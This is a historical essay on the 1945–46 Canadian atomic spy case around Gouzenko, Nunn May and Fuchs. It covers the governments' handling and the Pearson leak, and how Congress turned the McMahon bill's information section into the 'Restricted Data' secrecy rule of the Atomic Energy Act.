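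Later writers mostly consider Nunn May less important. The historian Amy Knight, quoted in historyofrights.ca's *Alan Nunn May*, calls him the only link between the Canadian ring and atomic espionage, and a "rather tenuous" one. Cathcart places him in the second rank of atomic spies. Knight is right about the bomb, since Nunn May knew little about how to build one. But if he did copy the library's reports, he gave the Soviet Union a substantial body of theory for the reactors that make plutonium, so "tenuous" understates the link.

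Klaus Fuchs, by contrast, had extensive access to secret atomic work. He was a German physicist and Communist who had taken refuge in Britain and joined its atomic project. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through porous barriers that let the lighter atoms through slightly faster. He was one of three Britons with complete access to that work, and by 1951 gaseous diffusion was the only production process Oak Ridge used. Later in 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the laboratory withheld no information from him.

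Fuchs gave the Soviet Union extensive written data on the diffusion process and the weapons, and material on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. The committee's staff thought he had probably also supplied the mathematics of the explosive lenses, the shaped charges used for implosion. Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, had sketched the lenses for the same courier but could not provide the formula. Groves and Oppenheimer estimated that Fuchs alone might have saved the Soviet programme about a year.

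Fuchs, unlike Nunn May, could supply what the Smyth Report had left out about implosion, the diffusion barriers and the amount of material in a bomb. Gouzenko's papers did not lead the authorities to Fuchs, and the British government had vouched for him to the Americans, as it had for Nunn May. He was still at Los Alamos when the Ottawa case became public in February 1946, and he worked there until June.

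## How the spy case was kept secret and then made public, September 1945 to March 1946

For five months after Gouzenko defected, the Canadian, British and American governments kept his story from the public while they argued about what to do with it. Much of the evidence about that argument comes from telegrams sent through the New York office of William Stephenson, the Canadian who ran British intelligence in the Americas. The telegrams call Nunn May "Primrose" and Gouzenko "Corby", a name that Canada Declassified also finds in Canadian government records. They show fairly clearly who wanted publicity and who feared it, but not who gave the story to the American broadcaster who broke it on 3 February 1946. Historians have blamed Hoover of the FBI, British officials and Groves. Groves had a direct interest in the atomic bill then before the Senate.

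### Who knew in the autumn of 1945

FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told the White House about the case on 12 September, a week after the defection. Mackenzie King discussed it with Truman in Washington on 30 September. Stephenson reported the next day, in a telegram reproduced on historyofrights.ca, that Truman had not committed himself to any course and had said only that London, Washington and Ottawa must act together.

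Secretary of State Byrnes was less well informed. On 7 October, Canadian and British diplomats warned the State Department that police in London might arrest Nunn May that night. Byrnes knew about Nunn May but had not realised how far the network reached into Canada and the United States. He agreed that security had to come first but hoped to avoid an arrest. He thought the Soviet government would call the affair a fabrication and link it to the recent meeting of foreign ministers.

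Moscow learned of the case almost as soon as Washington did, through Philby, who was reporting on Gouzenko by 17 September. In a passage quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Igor Gouzenko*, Philby recalled that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, asked for his opinion when Stephenson's first report came in. He was still following the case on 22 November, when, according to an MI5 file at The National Archives in London, he read a telegram about King's intentions to an MI5 officer over the telephone.

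The network soon had warning. After her arrest, Emma Woikin told the police that someone had told her in early October to stop work because there might be trouble. British intelligence also had a Soviet agent's letters to his wife, which seemed to show that a general alert had gone out in Canada and the United States shortly after Gouzenko disappeared. By the end of October, the secrecy was mainly serving diplomacy. MacDonald, the British High Commissioner in Ottawa, argued that further delay would do little harm to police work because the agents had presumably already destroyed any incriminating evidence.

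The secret had begun to leak by October, when a waiter at an Ottawa restaurant asked a plain-clothes policeman whether he knew anything about a Russian embassy employee who had vanished with some papers.

### What Ottawa, London and Washington wanted

King had at first wanted to stay out of the matter, and he was also suspicious of Gouzenko's motives, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Igor Sergeievich Gouzenko*. King feared that a scandal would damage the coming talks on international control of atomic energy.

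On 26 September Malcolm MacDonald sent London three possible policies. The governments could deal with the case so quietly that the Russians would not know they had been found out. They could publish the whole story. Or the American and British leaders could tell Stalin privately what they knew and offer to keep it secret if he stopped the spying. MacDonald thought publication would discredit Communist parties in the West, but he called the objections to it "overwhelming" because it would probably destroy any chance of better relations with the Soviet Union. He preferred the private approach and suggested combining it with "some helpful policy about the secret of atomic bomb". King was considering a similar approach.

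Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, disagreed. He replied on 28 September that the governments should arrest and prosecute the agents in the normal way and accept the publicity, which he did not expect to affect Soviet policy. MI5 wanted Nunn May convicted and hoped that questioning the Canadian suspects might produce the evidence it lacked.

British officials also worried about American opinion. Stephenson saw King in New York after the meeting with Truman, and reported that King now considered the case a heaven-sent opportunity "to put the whole world on warning". Stephenson had told King that if the story came out, they should "play up" the ring's interest in American military secrets, such as troop movements. Otherwise, American newspapers might attack Britain for allowing "tube alloy leakages" ("tube alloys" was the British code name for atomic work).

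Attlee and King met on 21 October and agreed that the police could question suspects who worked for the government, but without charges or publicity. Two days later, officials in London decided that this was unworkable. The instruction covered about fourteen people, and the police could not question so many properly without detaining them. Detentions were bound to become known.

Attlee and King then agreed to leave the suspects alone until the leaders meeting in Washington in November had decided how to handle the atomic problem, since publicity might prejudice the talks. According to a Foreign Office paper written for the talks, if the leaders decided to share the secrets of the bomb with Moscow, it would no longer matter much whether Nunn May escaped there with his knowledge, and publicity was best avoided. If they decided against sharing, they would have to judge whether acting against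 him was worth the risk of driving him to flee. The paper added that some people in the West might think the Russians had been justified in trying to find out about the bomb, though not in collecting the rest of the material.

Attlee and King took an agreed plan to Truman and Byrnes on 14 November, the day before the three leaders issued their declaration on atomic energy. Under the plan, the police would act in the last week of November, Canada would appoint a royal commission and demand Zabotin's recall, and King would make a public statement. The two prime ministers considered publicity unavoidable once the police had acted, and proposed that the governments guide it as far as possible. King had therefore accepted publicity in principle, on the understanding that the Americans would act too.

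Truman agreed to the plan, provided it did not interfere with a new American case. Elizabeth Bentley, who had carried messages between Soviet agents in the United States, had gone to the FBI earlier that month, and the FBI had identified about thirty people from her account. On 16 November Byrnes and King agreed to wait two weeks. The British ambassador heard that Hoover had asked Truman for more time to question Bentley. Stephenson's office, however, reported that the FBI was eager to proceed with the Canadian case and that the State Department was causing the delay.

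The Americans withdrew their objection on 27 November, when Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, told the Canadian ambassador that Canada could act whenever it liked. Acheson expected no results from the Bentley case for a considerable time, and he would not say whether Washington had any political objection. King would have to act alone, so he looked for a quieter approach. He considered telling the Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, what Canada knew, requesting the recall of Zabotin and his staff, and having department heads question the suspects in confidence.

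The Canadian police and British intelligence both objected. MI5 wired the police commissioner, Stuart Wood, that the Soviet government would take a protest without prosecutions as a sign of weak evidence. King gave up the idea and exchanged friendly remarks with Zarubin, who flew home the next day. Wood apparently told King that Hoover wanted no action, so some historians have held Hoover responsible for the change of plan. *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help* (Molinaro 2017) blames MI5 instead and describes its telegram as an instruction to stop King. The telegram was blunt, but it offered advice to police who already opposed the plan for their own reasons.

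By 7 December King had decided not to risk a public quarrel with Moscow unless the United States took similar action. That remained the position until January, when ministers gathered in London for the first meetings of the United Nations. On 22 January Byrnes told Bevin and Louis St Laurent, the Canadian Minister of Justice, that he did not object to Canada's going ahead, and Bevin did not object either. The decision was now King's, and he had still not made it by the end of the month.

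### Drew Pearson's broadcasts

On Sunday 3 February, the Washington columnist Drew Pearson announced on his weekly radio programme that King had informed Truman of a very serious situation affecting relations with Russia. Pearson said that a Soviet agent had surrendered in Canada and confessed to "a gigantic Russian espionage network" in both countries. According to Pearson, Russian agents had been surveying Canadian lakes and Alaskan waterways, and others held positions in the American and Canadian governments. He also said that senior American officials believed a group of military-minded men near the top in Moscow meant to dominate Iran, Turkey, the Balkans and perhaps more. The extracts from the broadcast that British intelligence cabled to London, now at The National Archives, don't mention the atomic bomb or a British scientist.

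Two days after the broadcast, the British ambassador reported that it had attracted no public attention, and the Canadian police said that the press there had not reported it. King ordered a royal commission on 4 February, the cabinet approved it the next day, and the two judges began reading Gouzenko's documents in secret. They planned to hear him in private before the inquiry became known, and expected this stage to take two or three weeks. The telegrams do not give King's reasons. Pearson probably prompted him, since the order came so soon after the broadcast, but ministers had been preparing for such an inquiry since November and had just obtained American consent.

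The effect of Pearson's second broadcast, on 10 February, is better documented. He predicted that within three weeks Canada would stage "one of the most dramatic trials in history", with Canadian officials as defendants. The commissioners then decided to have the suspects detained before his next Sunday programme. The police first chose 17 February, but changed the date to Friday the 15th because some suspects might leave Ottawa for the weekend.

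### The detentions and the first headlines

On 6 October, the cabinet had secretly passed an order allowing the Minister of Justice to hold and question people without charge. It did so under the War Measures Act, an emergency law still in force after the fighting had ended. The police used the order before dawn on 15 February and within a few days had thirteen people in custody. One of them, Squadron Leader Poland, a former air force security officer, told his wife as the police took him away that if she heard nothing in three days she could look for him in the mines of Siberia. The police held the detainees in a guarded barracks outside Ottawa, lit by searchlights at night, and allowed them no visitors.

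The first list included only current and former Canadian government employees. It omitted Fred Rose and Sam Carr, the Communist organisers who had recruited several of them. Stephenson's office thought the omission was meant to spare King's Liberal Party embarrassment over an earlier electoral deal with the Communists. Canadian officials said the two men were left out because the inquiry was supposed to be a "house cleaning" of government departments.

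King said in a statement that afternoon that secret information had reached unauthorised people, including staff of "a foreign mission in Ottawa". He did not name the Soviet Union or the suspects, or say what kind of information it was or how many people the police were holding. An hour before releasing the statement, he had told the Soviet chargé d'affaires which mission he meant. Officials had planned to say little because they hoped the police could then question the detainees for two or three days before anyone demanded lawyers for them.

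Newspapers had little to report, so they speculated, and by the following morning they were linking the arrests to the Soviet Union and the atomic bomb. The *Montreal Gazette* carried an article by Pearson, and Toronto papers put the number of detainees at 50. A telegram of 19 February, in another MI5 file at The National Archives, described the Canadian press as "speculating wildly" and continually stressing the atomic side of the case. On 20 February the Soviet government admitted that its staff had received secret information, which removed any remaining doubt about which foreign mission was involved.

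The commission's first interim report, issued on 4 March, named four of the detainees: Woikin, Lunan, Mazerall and Willsher. According to Molinaro, the *New York Times* responded that a military attaché could have obtained much of the material by asking for it. That was fair for some of the documents, but not for the radar reports or the uranium.

### Who told Pearson?

Reg Whitaker and Gary Marcuse, in their history *Cold War Canada*, and Amy Knight attribute the leak to Hoover. He had the information and reasons to leak it. He wanted the FBI to keep a leading role while Truman reorganised American intelligence, and the government's reluctance to act on Bentley's allegations frustrated him.

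The main document behind this theory is a telegram of 10 January 1946 from MI6's office in New York. One of its representatives had discovered that Pearson knew something about both the Canadian and Bentley cases. The representative thought Hoover himself might have told Pearson in confidence, hoping for his support in the reorganisation. The officer who sent the telegram was more inclined to suspect the State Department, but he suggested that if Pearson went on to praise the FBI and hint at the Bentley case, Hoover was probably the source.

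The telegram proves that Pearson had part of the story more than three weeks before he used it. The identification of Hoover is a guess, and the representative had not tried to draw Pearson out. The suggested test gave a mixed result. Pearson spoke of Soviet agents in the American government, but the cabled extracts contain no praise of the FBI. His remarks about Soviet ambitions in Iran, Turkey and the Balkans could as easily have come from a diplomat.

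In early January the FBI was also preparing a report on the Bentley case for the State Department, hoping the department would quietly dismiss the people she had named. A broadcast about spies in government might have put them on their guard, which would have been a reason for Hoover to avoid one. But it might also have forced a reluctant department to act, so this does not clear him.

Molinaro thinks British officials were probably behind the leak. His best evidence is a memorandum of October 1945, which he attributes to Roger Hollis, the MI5 officer handling the case. The memorandum compares ways of dealing with the spies and mentions "an inspired but unofficial leakage to the press" as a possible route to prosecutions. According to a telegram of 7 December, nothing seemed likely to change King's mind "except perhaps a press leak in Canada" or alarming new discoveries.

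These papers prove that British intelligence officers had thought of a leak and could see its advantages, but they contain no order to arrange one. Molinaro claims more than the papers support. He argues that events followed the October memorandum exactly, but the memorandum predicted that a leak would provoke a Soviet protest, which would lead to an inquiry. King appointed his commission without a Soviet protest. Molinaro also attributes the December telegram to MacDonald, whose name does not appear on it. Its writer, apparently an intelligence officer, concluded that the case would most likely have to wait for the FBI.

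Molinaro treats Stephenson as an early advocate of publicity. Stephenson's telegram of 1 October supports this better than the passage Molinaro quotes about revealing the story to the world, which comes from a September telegram in which MacDonald rejected the idea. Pearson's first broadcast presented the affair much as Stephenson had wanted, emphasizing American interests and not mentioning a British physicist. Stephenson's biography names him and Hoover as Pearson's sources, though Stephenson tended to embellish and got on badly with Hoover.

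The January telegram counts against a British plot. In a secret message to his headquarters, an MI6 officer tried to work out who had talked to Pearson, and London replied that the Canadians might like to know "from what direction" their hand could be forced. MI5 also seems to have been unprepared. It had asked for a week's notice before questioning Nunn May but got only a few days, and MacDonald apologised for the rush. Stephenson or someone near him could have acted without telling London, but no known document shows that anyone did. On this evidence, the source was more likely an American official in the FBI or the State Department.

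### How the bomb entered the story

Wellerstein writes that Groves leaked the information about Gouzenko. In his account, a spy ring in Canada did not worry Groves much, but Groves saw how useful it would be against people who wanted less secrecy. Wellerstein's essay cites no document for the leak. Groves did have a motive, since he had been objecting to the McMahon bill's security provisions, and he also knew about Nunn May.

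An earlier leak gives the theory some support. In early December 1945 the *New York Journal-American* ran a story about Arthur Adams, a Soviet agent who had obtained material from a physicist at the Chicago laboratory in 1944. The FBI privately told British intelligence that the source was probably one of Groves's men or someone attached to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because they were the only people outside the FBI who normally saw reports on atomic leaks. This suggests that officials suspected Groves's organisation of using the press two months before Pearson's broadcast, but it is weak evidence that they were right, because the FBI was afraid of being blamed for the leak.

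Groves seems an unlikely source for Pearson's first broadcast. If he wanted to discredit open atomic research, he would hardly have supplied a story about Alaskan waterways and left out the bomb. He is a more plausible source for the atomic details that reached American reporters and politicians after the arrests, and in March he was writing to a senator about Nunn May's visits to Chicago. Different people may well have revealed the spy ring and reported that it had been after the bomb.

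The second report may not have come from a leak. Canadian radio stations were speculating about atomic secrets on the evening of 15 February, within hours of King's statement. Six months after Hiroshima, it was obvious to guess that the secret information was atomic, since Canada was known to have worked on the bomb. C. D. Howe, the minister responsible for Canada's atomic research, then announced that the case did not involve atomic information. The commissioners already had evidence about Nunn May, and British officials called the denial "ill-advised". Newspapers took it as a reason to think that the case did involve atomic information. Confirmation came on 4 March, when the London police arrested Nunn May.

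## How the Senate committee rewrote the McMahon bill, February to June 1946

The Senate committee opened hearings on the McMahon bill on 22 January 1946. The hearings were still under way when the Canadian police detained their suspects on 15 February, and they ran until 4 April. By mid-April the committee had rewritten the section on information. McMahon's original text started from the freedom to publish, but the committee's version made a whole field of knowledge secret by law until officials chose to release it.

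McMahon could not have pushed his draft through unchanged. The printed hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy list among its members Richard Russell, Tom Connally, Harry Byrd, Millard Tydings and Arthur Vandenberg, all of whom had far more standing in the Senate than he did. Another member, Edwin Johnson, had sponsored the May-Johnson bill. In early February, Truman helped McMahon by writing a letter in which he endorsed an all-civilian commission and asked that controls on information not stifle scientific progress. But Vandenberg and others had been worrying about disclosures to Moscow since December.

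### Groves's complaint about the hearings

On 18 February, three days after the detentions, the *Pittsburgh Press* carried a United Press report in which Groves said that the country had lost more security on the bomb in the past four weeks than during its entire wartime development. According to the report, which appears in *Canada espionage case (2-15-46)*, an online transcription of newspapers from that week, he would not say where the leaks were. Four weeks earlier was 21 January, the day before the hearings on the McMahon bill began. The Ottawa spies had done their work in 1945, so Groves was apparently complaining about Americans.

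Unnamed Army officers were more explicit, telling United Press that secrets were escaping through careless talk by people who had worked on the bomb and through testimony before McMahon's committee. They believed that witnesses could not argue about atomic policy without revealing something valuable, and that the testimony had gone into technical matters that did little to help Congress decide anything. One officer compared the situation to "two boys discussing an auto". Committee sources angrily denied the charge. They said that the committee had repeatedly warned witnesses not to reveal anything confidential, and that senators had saved sensitive questions for closed sessions. One source said the thick volumes of printed testimony contained no atomic knowledge previously regarded as confidential.

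The committee had the stronger case, since anyone could read its transcripts and the officers did not cite a single passage from them. The officers explained that identifying a leak would draw attention to it. That was a reasonable precaution, but it made the accusation impossible to check.

Groves's comparison, taken literally, contradicted what he had known for months about Nunn May's dealings with the GRU in the summer of 1945. No witness at the Senate hearings is known to have revealed anything comparable.

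Groves had better reason to think that wartime habits were breaking down. The officers said that compartmentalization had been weakening since the victory over Japan. Groves saw the freer talk as a problem, but some committee members and some of the scientists who testified wanted compartmentalization to weaken because they thought peacetime research needed people who understood more than their own part of the work.

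Newspaper readers came across Groves's complaint in the middle of the spy story. The United Press report noted that Ottawa had denied that the Canadian leaks involved atomic information, but that Drew Pearson had contradicted this on the radio the night before. Pearson said that the Canadian ring had supplied Russia with atomic bomb secrets, and that a Russian agent had been allowed to sail from Seattle with the data in a suitcase. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that Groves was talking about the spies, although his complaint had almost nothing to do with the Canadian case.

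The *Pittsburgh Press* was fairly restrained. Its editorial that day said it was not surprising that Moscow wanted information about the bomb, but very surprising that it would risk American friendship to steal it. The paper called on the administration to start talking and advised Americans to reserve judgement until they had all the facts.

### The gaps in the Espionage Act

The Army officers also complained that the Espionage Act was too weak to stop the flow of information. Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, made the same case to the committee. He said the Act did not clearly forbid people, even present or former government employees, to pass on military information in conversation or in personal letters "unless actual subversive intent can be shown". It also did not prevent anyone from sharing militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered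 or developed.

Both points were awkward for McMahon, because section 9 of his bill let the new commission restrict technical information only "within the meaning of the Espionage Act". If a chemist left Oak Ridge for a university and, meaning no harm, told his new colleagues how the plant purified its uranium, a prosecutor might have had no case against him, even if the commission had forbidden it. An engineer in a private company who worked out a separation method for himself could have described it in a journal, even if the commission was keeping the same method secret.

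The Canadian case did not expose either of these gaps. Nunn May had secretly passed information to a Soviet officer, knowing that it would help a foreign power, and doing so in Chicago would clearly have been an offence under the 1917 Act. The Act was weak against talkative scientists, whom Groves had been complaining about. Patterson's argument would have been just as good if Gouzenko had not defected, but it was probably easier to win in a month when newspapers were printing stories about atomic spies.

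The senators also knew more than the newspapers had reported. McMahon called Groves, Hoover and Byrnes to a closed session on the Canadian spy case, and Groves told the committee that Nunn May had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. Ottawa's public denial therefore cannot have reassured the senators for long.

### The Vandenberg amendment

Groves also testified in public in late February. He still wanted the armed services to have a larger part in running atomic energy and to keep custody of the weapons. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, he also disliked McMahon's requirement that commissioners serve full-time because he thought more eminent people would accept a part-time post.

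Most of the committee shared his concern about the military's role. On 12 March it voted six to one, with McMahon against, to adopt Vandenberg's amendment creating a board of military advisers. The commission would have had to consult the board on anything the board considered relevant to the common defence and security, and the board could have taken disagreements to the president. Because almost any decision about uranium could affect defence, McMahon and his supporters thought the board would end up supervising the civilians.

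Henry Wallace denounced the amendment, the scientists' federation and its allied civic groups campaigned against it, and the committee received many letters of protest. Vandenberg had some reason to feel unfairly treated. In October 1945 he had used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold up the May-Johnson bill in the Senate, as *The Manhattan Project* recounts, which gave the scientists time to organise against it. They now treated him as the Army's spokesman.

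The Canadian case entered this argument on 20 March, when Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican on McMahon's committee, read the Senate a letter from Groves about Nunn May. *Knows Too Much*, a dispatch in the next day's *Greymouth Evening Star* in New Zealand, called the letter the climax of a furious debate over how far the Army should take part in the proposed commission. Groves wrote that Nunn May knew in general how the bomb was made, knew something about how the American plants operated, and could have supplied unauthorised people with small samples of plutonium and uranium. Groves added that he had refused Nunn May another visit to Chicago in the spring of 1945 because the physicist was learning too much.

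Much of the letter was about what Nunn May could have done. Nunn May, who was still awaiting trial, had confessed to handing over uranium, but not plutonium, and he knew little about the bomb itself. Groves did not say otherwise, but a senator listening to the letter might not have noticed the difference between "could have" and "did".

The press made the letter sound worse. According to the New Zealand dispatch, the *New York Times* thought it even more serious because Nunn May also knew about the Canadian atomic project. The dispatch cited informed American sources who believed that the plutonium works on the Ottawa River were so advanced that Canada could probably now make atomic bombs. They were wrong, because the large reactor at Chalk River did not start up until July 1947 and Canada could not have produced enough plutonium for a weapon without it.

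The letter was also a doubtful argument for the amendment. Groves cited Nunn May as proof of the value of compartmentalization, and the system did work when Groves refused him a last visit. But it had failed earlier, when Groves's officers let Nunn May into the Chicago laboratory several times because British intelligence had vouched for him. A board of officers advising a civilian commission would have had no better means of detecting him. The case was a reason to check foreign scientists more carefully, whoever was in charge.

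Hickenlooper said he favoured eventual international control of atomic energy, but that until it came the United States should imitate the Pilgrim Fathers, "who went to church with their muskets loaded". He was a moderate in this debate, as he supported military advice to a civilian commission and had not asked the Senate to hand atomic energy back to the Army.

Early in April Vandenberg accepted a narrower version. The War and Navy departments would choose the members of a Military Liaison Committee, which would deal with the military applications of atomic energy but no longer with everything that touched on defence. This gave the armed services an official place beside the commission and kept the commissioners civilian, which was enough for both McMahon and the War Department.

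TIME's *All Over Again*, written just after an earlier tentative agreement collapsed, summarizes the committee's first five months. It reports that the senators had agreed from the beginning that the United States should keep the secret, even though scientists kept telling them there was no secret to keep, and that they were arguing about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. A senator could therefore vote for McMahon's commission and still want a strict information clause, and the struggle over the military board left such a clause with few determined opponents.

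### "Dissemination" becomes "Control"

The committee's April revisions began with the bill's declaration of policy. McMahon had wanted atomic energy to serve public welfare, a higher standard of living, free enterprise and world peace. The committee kept these aims but made all of them subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The information section, formerly section 9 and now section 10, reflected the same priority.

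| | McMahon's section 9, December 1945 | The committee's section 10, April 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Dissemination of Information" | "Control of Information" |
| Guiding principle | Free release of basic science and "maximum liberality" with related technical information | Control of information so as to protect the common defence and security |
| How it divides information | By kind: basic science or technical method | By subject: atomic weapons, fissionable material and atomic power |
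| Position if the commission does nothing | Basic science is open | Everything in the category is secret |
| The commission's main power | To restrict technical information | To release information |
| Legal backing | The Espionage Act | Offences of its own, alongside the Espionage Act |

The committee reached this text in stages. It gave up trying to separate basic science from technical methods, which had always been hard to distinguish, and deleted the sentence that made free dissemination the rule. It also dropped a draft provision that would have let the Secretaries of War and the Navy issue their own additional regulations on information about military uses. In practice, that provision would have given the armed services much of the control over publication that the scientists had fought to deny them the previous autumn. Wellerstein describes the final clause as the last of several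 awkward attempts to let the commission enforce secrecy without letting it make things secret.

That clause created a new legal category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and all data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. It excluded anything that the commission decided from time to time "may be published without adversely affecting" the nation's defence and security.

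Section 9 would probably have let anyone publish the graphite measurement that American physicists had withheld in 1940. Under section 10, it would have been secret until the commission released it. The measurement indicated that a graphite reactor would work, and such reactors make plutonium, so it would have counted as data on the production of fissionable material. The committee had closed the loophole by restricting a great deal of science that McMahon's first bill would have let people publish.

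Almost any fact about uranium might "concern" the production of fissionable material, and the clause did not say how close the connection had to be. It also treated power stations the same way as bombs. This was easier to defend in 1946 than later, because a power reactor would also produce plutonium, and nobody had yet built a commercial one.

Section 10 was a sharp reversal of McMahon's December bill, but physicists at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge were already working under much the same rule in April 1946. Everything the Manhattan Project had produced was secret unless officials had cleared it for release, as they had the Smyth Report. The committee wrote this wartime practice into peacetime law.

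The committee acknowledged that secrecy would not work for long. In its April report, it told the Senate that American secrets were matters of science and engineering "that other nations can and will discover". Keeping them gave "a certain temporary protection", which was growing weaker every day, and only vigorous research could preserve the American lead. The scientists had made the same arguments the previous autumn. The senators accepted this forecast but still thought a few years' protection was worth having. The spy case could only have strengthened that view, since a spy might save another country a year even if it would eventually have worked out the physics for itself.

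### Why Congress became the source of secrecy

Most American secrets become classified only when an official decides that a document is sensitive and stamps it. By contrast, as Relyea points out, information becomes Restricted Data without any act of government, and only a deliberate act can remove it from the category. Congress therefore made the decision to keep the information secret once, for the entire field. The commission received no power to classify such data because the statute had already done so.

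The May-Johnson bill would have left the rules to its commission, and McMahon's first bill had relied on the Espionage Act. The committee wanted a rule stronger than the Espionage Act without letting the commissioners invent secrets, so it defined the secrets itself. The commissioners could not add a new subject to the list, and anyone who disclosed something on it would be breaking a specific law.

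Wellerstein thinks the result was worse than May-Johnson. In his view the earlier bill assumed that atomic secrecy would work like any other military secrecy, whereas the committee built a separate system for one technology on reasoning he calls "monstrously bad". He overstates the contrast in saying that McMahon's original bill had no secrecy provisions at all, since section 9 let the commission restrict technical information. His main criticism, that section 10 made secrecy the default, is stronger. A commission under May-Johnson might have chosen to be far more secretive than the Restricted Data clause required, but that would have taken a decision. Under section 10, a commission that was timid, overworked or slow would keep everything secret simply by not acting. The wartime project had generated hundreds of thousands of documents, and the new commission would have to review nearly every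 one before releasing it.

The most controversial feature of the Restricted Data category is that it may apply to people who have never worked for the government or seen a secret document. The clause covered "all data" and did not mention where the data came from. It seems to mean that if a physicist designs a bomb on his own from public sources, the design is Restricted Data, and therefore secret, from the moment he thinks of it. Lawyers later called this "born secret" or "born classified", though neither phrase appears in the bill.

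It is uncertain whether the senators intended this. Wellerstein believes they were not considering private discoveries, because the same bill gave the government a monopoly of fissionable material and the plants that made it. In 1946 there was hardly any atomic research outside the government's control. But Patterson had specifically warned the committee about information developed by private persons, and a clause covering "all data" would address that concern.

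In July 1947 the Attorney General, Tom Clark, told the new commission that there was "considerable indication" Congress had meant the clause to include private work. He admitted that applying it to such work raised difficulties, and suggested that Congress could remove any doubt by adding the words "whatever the source of origin". Congress did not add them. The most likely explanation is that the senators heard the problem raised, saw no immediate case of it, and chose a broad phrase that spared them from deciding.

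James Newman, who had drafted much of the original bill and stayed on as the committee's special assistant, called the concept of Restricted Data "sweepingly inclusive in scope" in *Control of Information Relating to Atomic Energy*, a 1947 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He had fought the May-Johnson bill and had good reason to present the final law as a victory for that bill's opponents, so his description makes it hard to argue that later officials read the category's breadth into a narrower text.

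The revised bill kept much of the old language about encouraging research and the exchange of ideas, which conflicted with the new controls. According to Wellerstein, McMahon said the contradiction was deliberate, because the search for a policy between the two extremes would produce rational discussion. Wellerstein is scornful of this explanation and attributes it to inexperience. McMahon may also have been trying to present the bill as favorably as he could, since he needed the support of ten colleagues who had greatly changed the version he introduced.

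### Why the scientists did not fight the clause

In October 1945, the House tried to limit hearings on the May-Johnson bill to one day. According to the National WWII Museum, Condon, Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey were among those who called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". There was no similar protest six months later, when a Senate committee adopted an information rule that was in some ways stricter than the May-Johnson bill's.

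Wellerstein gives two reasons. The scientists' movement had lost momentum by the spring, and its members mostly wanted Congress to pass something that did not put the military in charge. The second reason fits what they had said in the autumn. According to *The Manhattan Project*, their chief complaint about the May-Johnson bill was that it would keep nuclear research under military control, which they had tolerated during the war but would not accept in peacetime. Its penalties for security violations also alarmed them. By April McMahon's bill had met their main complaint, but it still carried the threat of prison.

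The Vandenberg amendment also came at a bad time for anyone who cared about publication, because the campaign against it took up the second half of March, when the committee was settling the information section. Scientists could explain the danger of a military board in a sentence, and the public understood it immediately, but the difference between restricting information and declining to release it was much harder to explain in a letter to a senator. The scientists had used their influence to fight the board and had largely won, which left them in a poor position to demand another change in April.

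Some of the old grievances had also gone. The scientists could hardly complain of being ignored, since McMahon had held hearings for more than two months and had two of their allies, Condon and Newman, on his staff. The Army had also begun to release some wartime research. Its declassification office started full operation in March, applying rules that Tolman's committee had drawn up in November. A chemist at Oak Ridge who wanted to publish a harmless measurement could now at least submit it to someone with the authority to approve it.

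Delay had drawbacks too. Until Congress passed a law, Groves would go on running the laboratories under wartime rules, and many of their staff were leaving. A scientist who disliked section 10 could still reasonably prefer it to another year under the Army. He could also hope that civilian commissioners would release information generously, because the clause let them publish anything they judged safe. If he thought an international agreement was coming, he might have expected the whole system to be temporary.

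Wellerstein notes that most of the published arguments against the bill came from people who wanted it to be more liberal, such as contributors to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal that former project scientists had founded. Few legislators agreed with them by the time the bill came to a vote. The bill's more powerful opponents had thought it too lax, and the April changes satisfied most of them and the War Department.

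Some scientists later regretted the outcome. In 1949 Fermi told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that he avoided atomic energy when he taught nuclear physics in Chicago, although it would have been useful background for his students. He had a fair idea of what was secret, but he was afraid that a student would ask a question he could not answer. He thought people probably believed that more basic science was secret than really was, because "nobody knows exactly where the wall begins". That uncertainty came partly from the word "concerning" in the definition of Restricted Data, a word few people had objected to in the spring of 1946.

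### The Senate vote

The full Senate took up the bill on 1 June. TIME reported that senators debated it and passed it by voice vote in a little more than two hours, after adding two minor amendments. The committee's recommendations were otherwise unchanged. Because there was no roll call, the vote does not show whether any senator objected to section 10 or thought it too weak.

The Senate had approved a commission of five full-time civilians with sweeping powers over atomic research, production and engineering. The Military Liaison Committee would watch over the commission's military work, nine civilians chosen by the president would advise it, and a bipartisan congressional committee would oversee it. The senators had also tried to make the bill compatible with any future system of international control. Vandenberg, whose amendment had nearly wrecked the bill in March, called the finished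 version "a formula against world devastation". The bill then went to the House Military Affairs Committee, chaired by Andrew May.

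## The House debate and the secrecy rules in the final Act, June to August 1946

The McMahon bill had displaced one sponsored by Andrew May, the chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee. It spent more than a month in his committee, and May submitted the committee's report, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946* (1946), on 10 July. The committee's most disputed changes concerned the armed forces. One or two of the five commissioners would have to represent the services, and an officer on active duty would head the commission's Division of Military Application. The services could also make atomic weapons themselves if the president approved.

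The section on information was already strict when the Senate passed it. The House added a death penalty and compulsory FBI investigations, and removed a provision for sharing industrial information with other countries.

### The debate of 17 July

The full House took up the bill on 17 July. Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican on May's committee, asked for two extra hours of debate and got one, which made five in all. John McCormack, the majority leader, thought most members already knew how they would vote. Luce answered that in that case they knew more than those who had worked on the bill for six months, "because we are confused". When a member challenged the attendance that afternoon, the chairman counted 104 people on the floor.

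The Congressional Record (1946) for that day contains surprisingly little about the Ottawa spies. Between the opening of the debate and Luce's speech, only Harold Knutson, a Minnesota Republican who wanted military men on the commission, referred to them directly. He said that "the leaks that took place in Canada all came from civilians" and that he could not find a single officer who had betrayed his trust.

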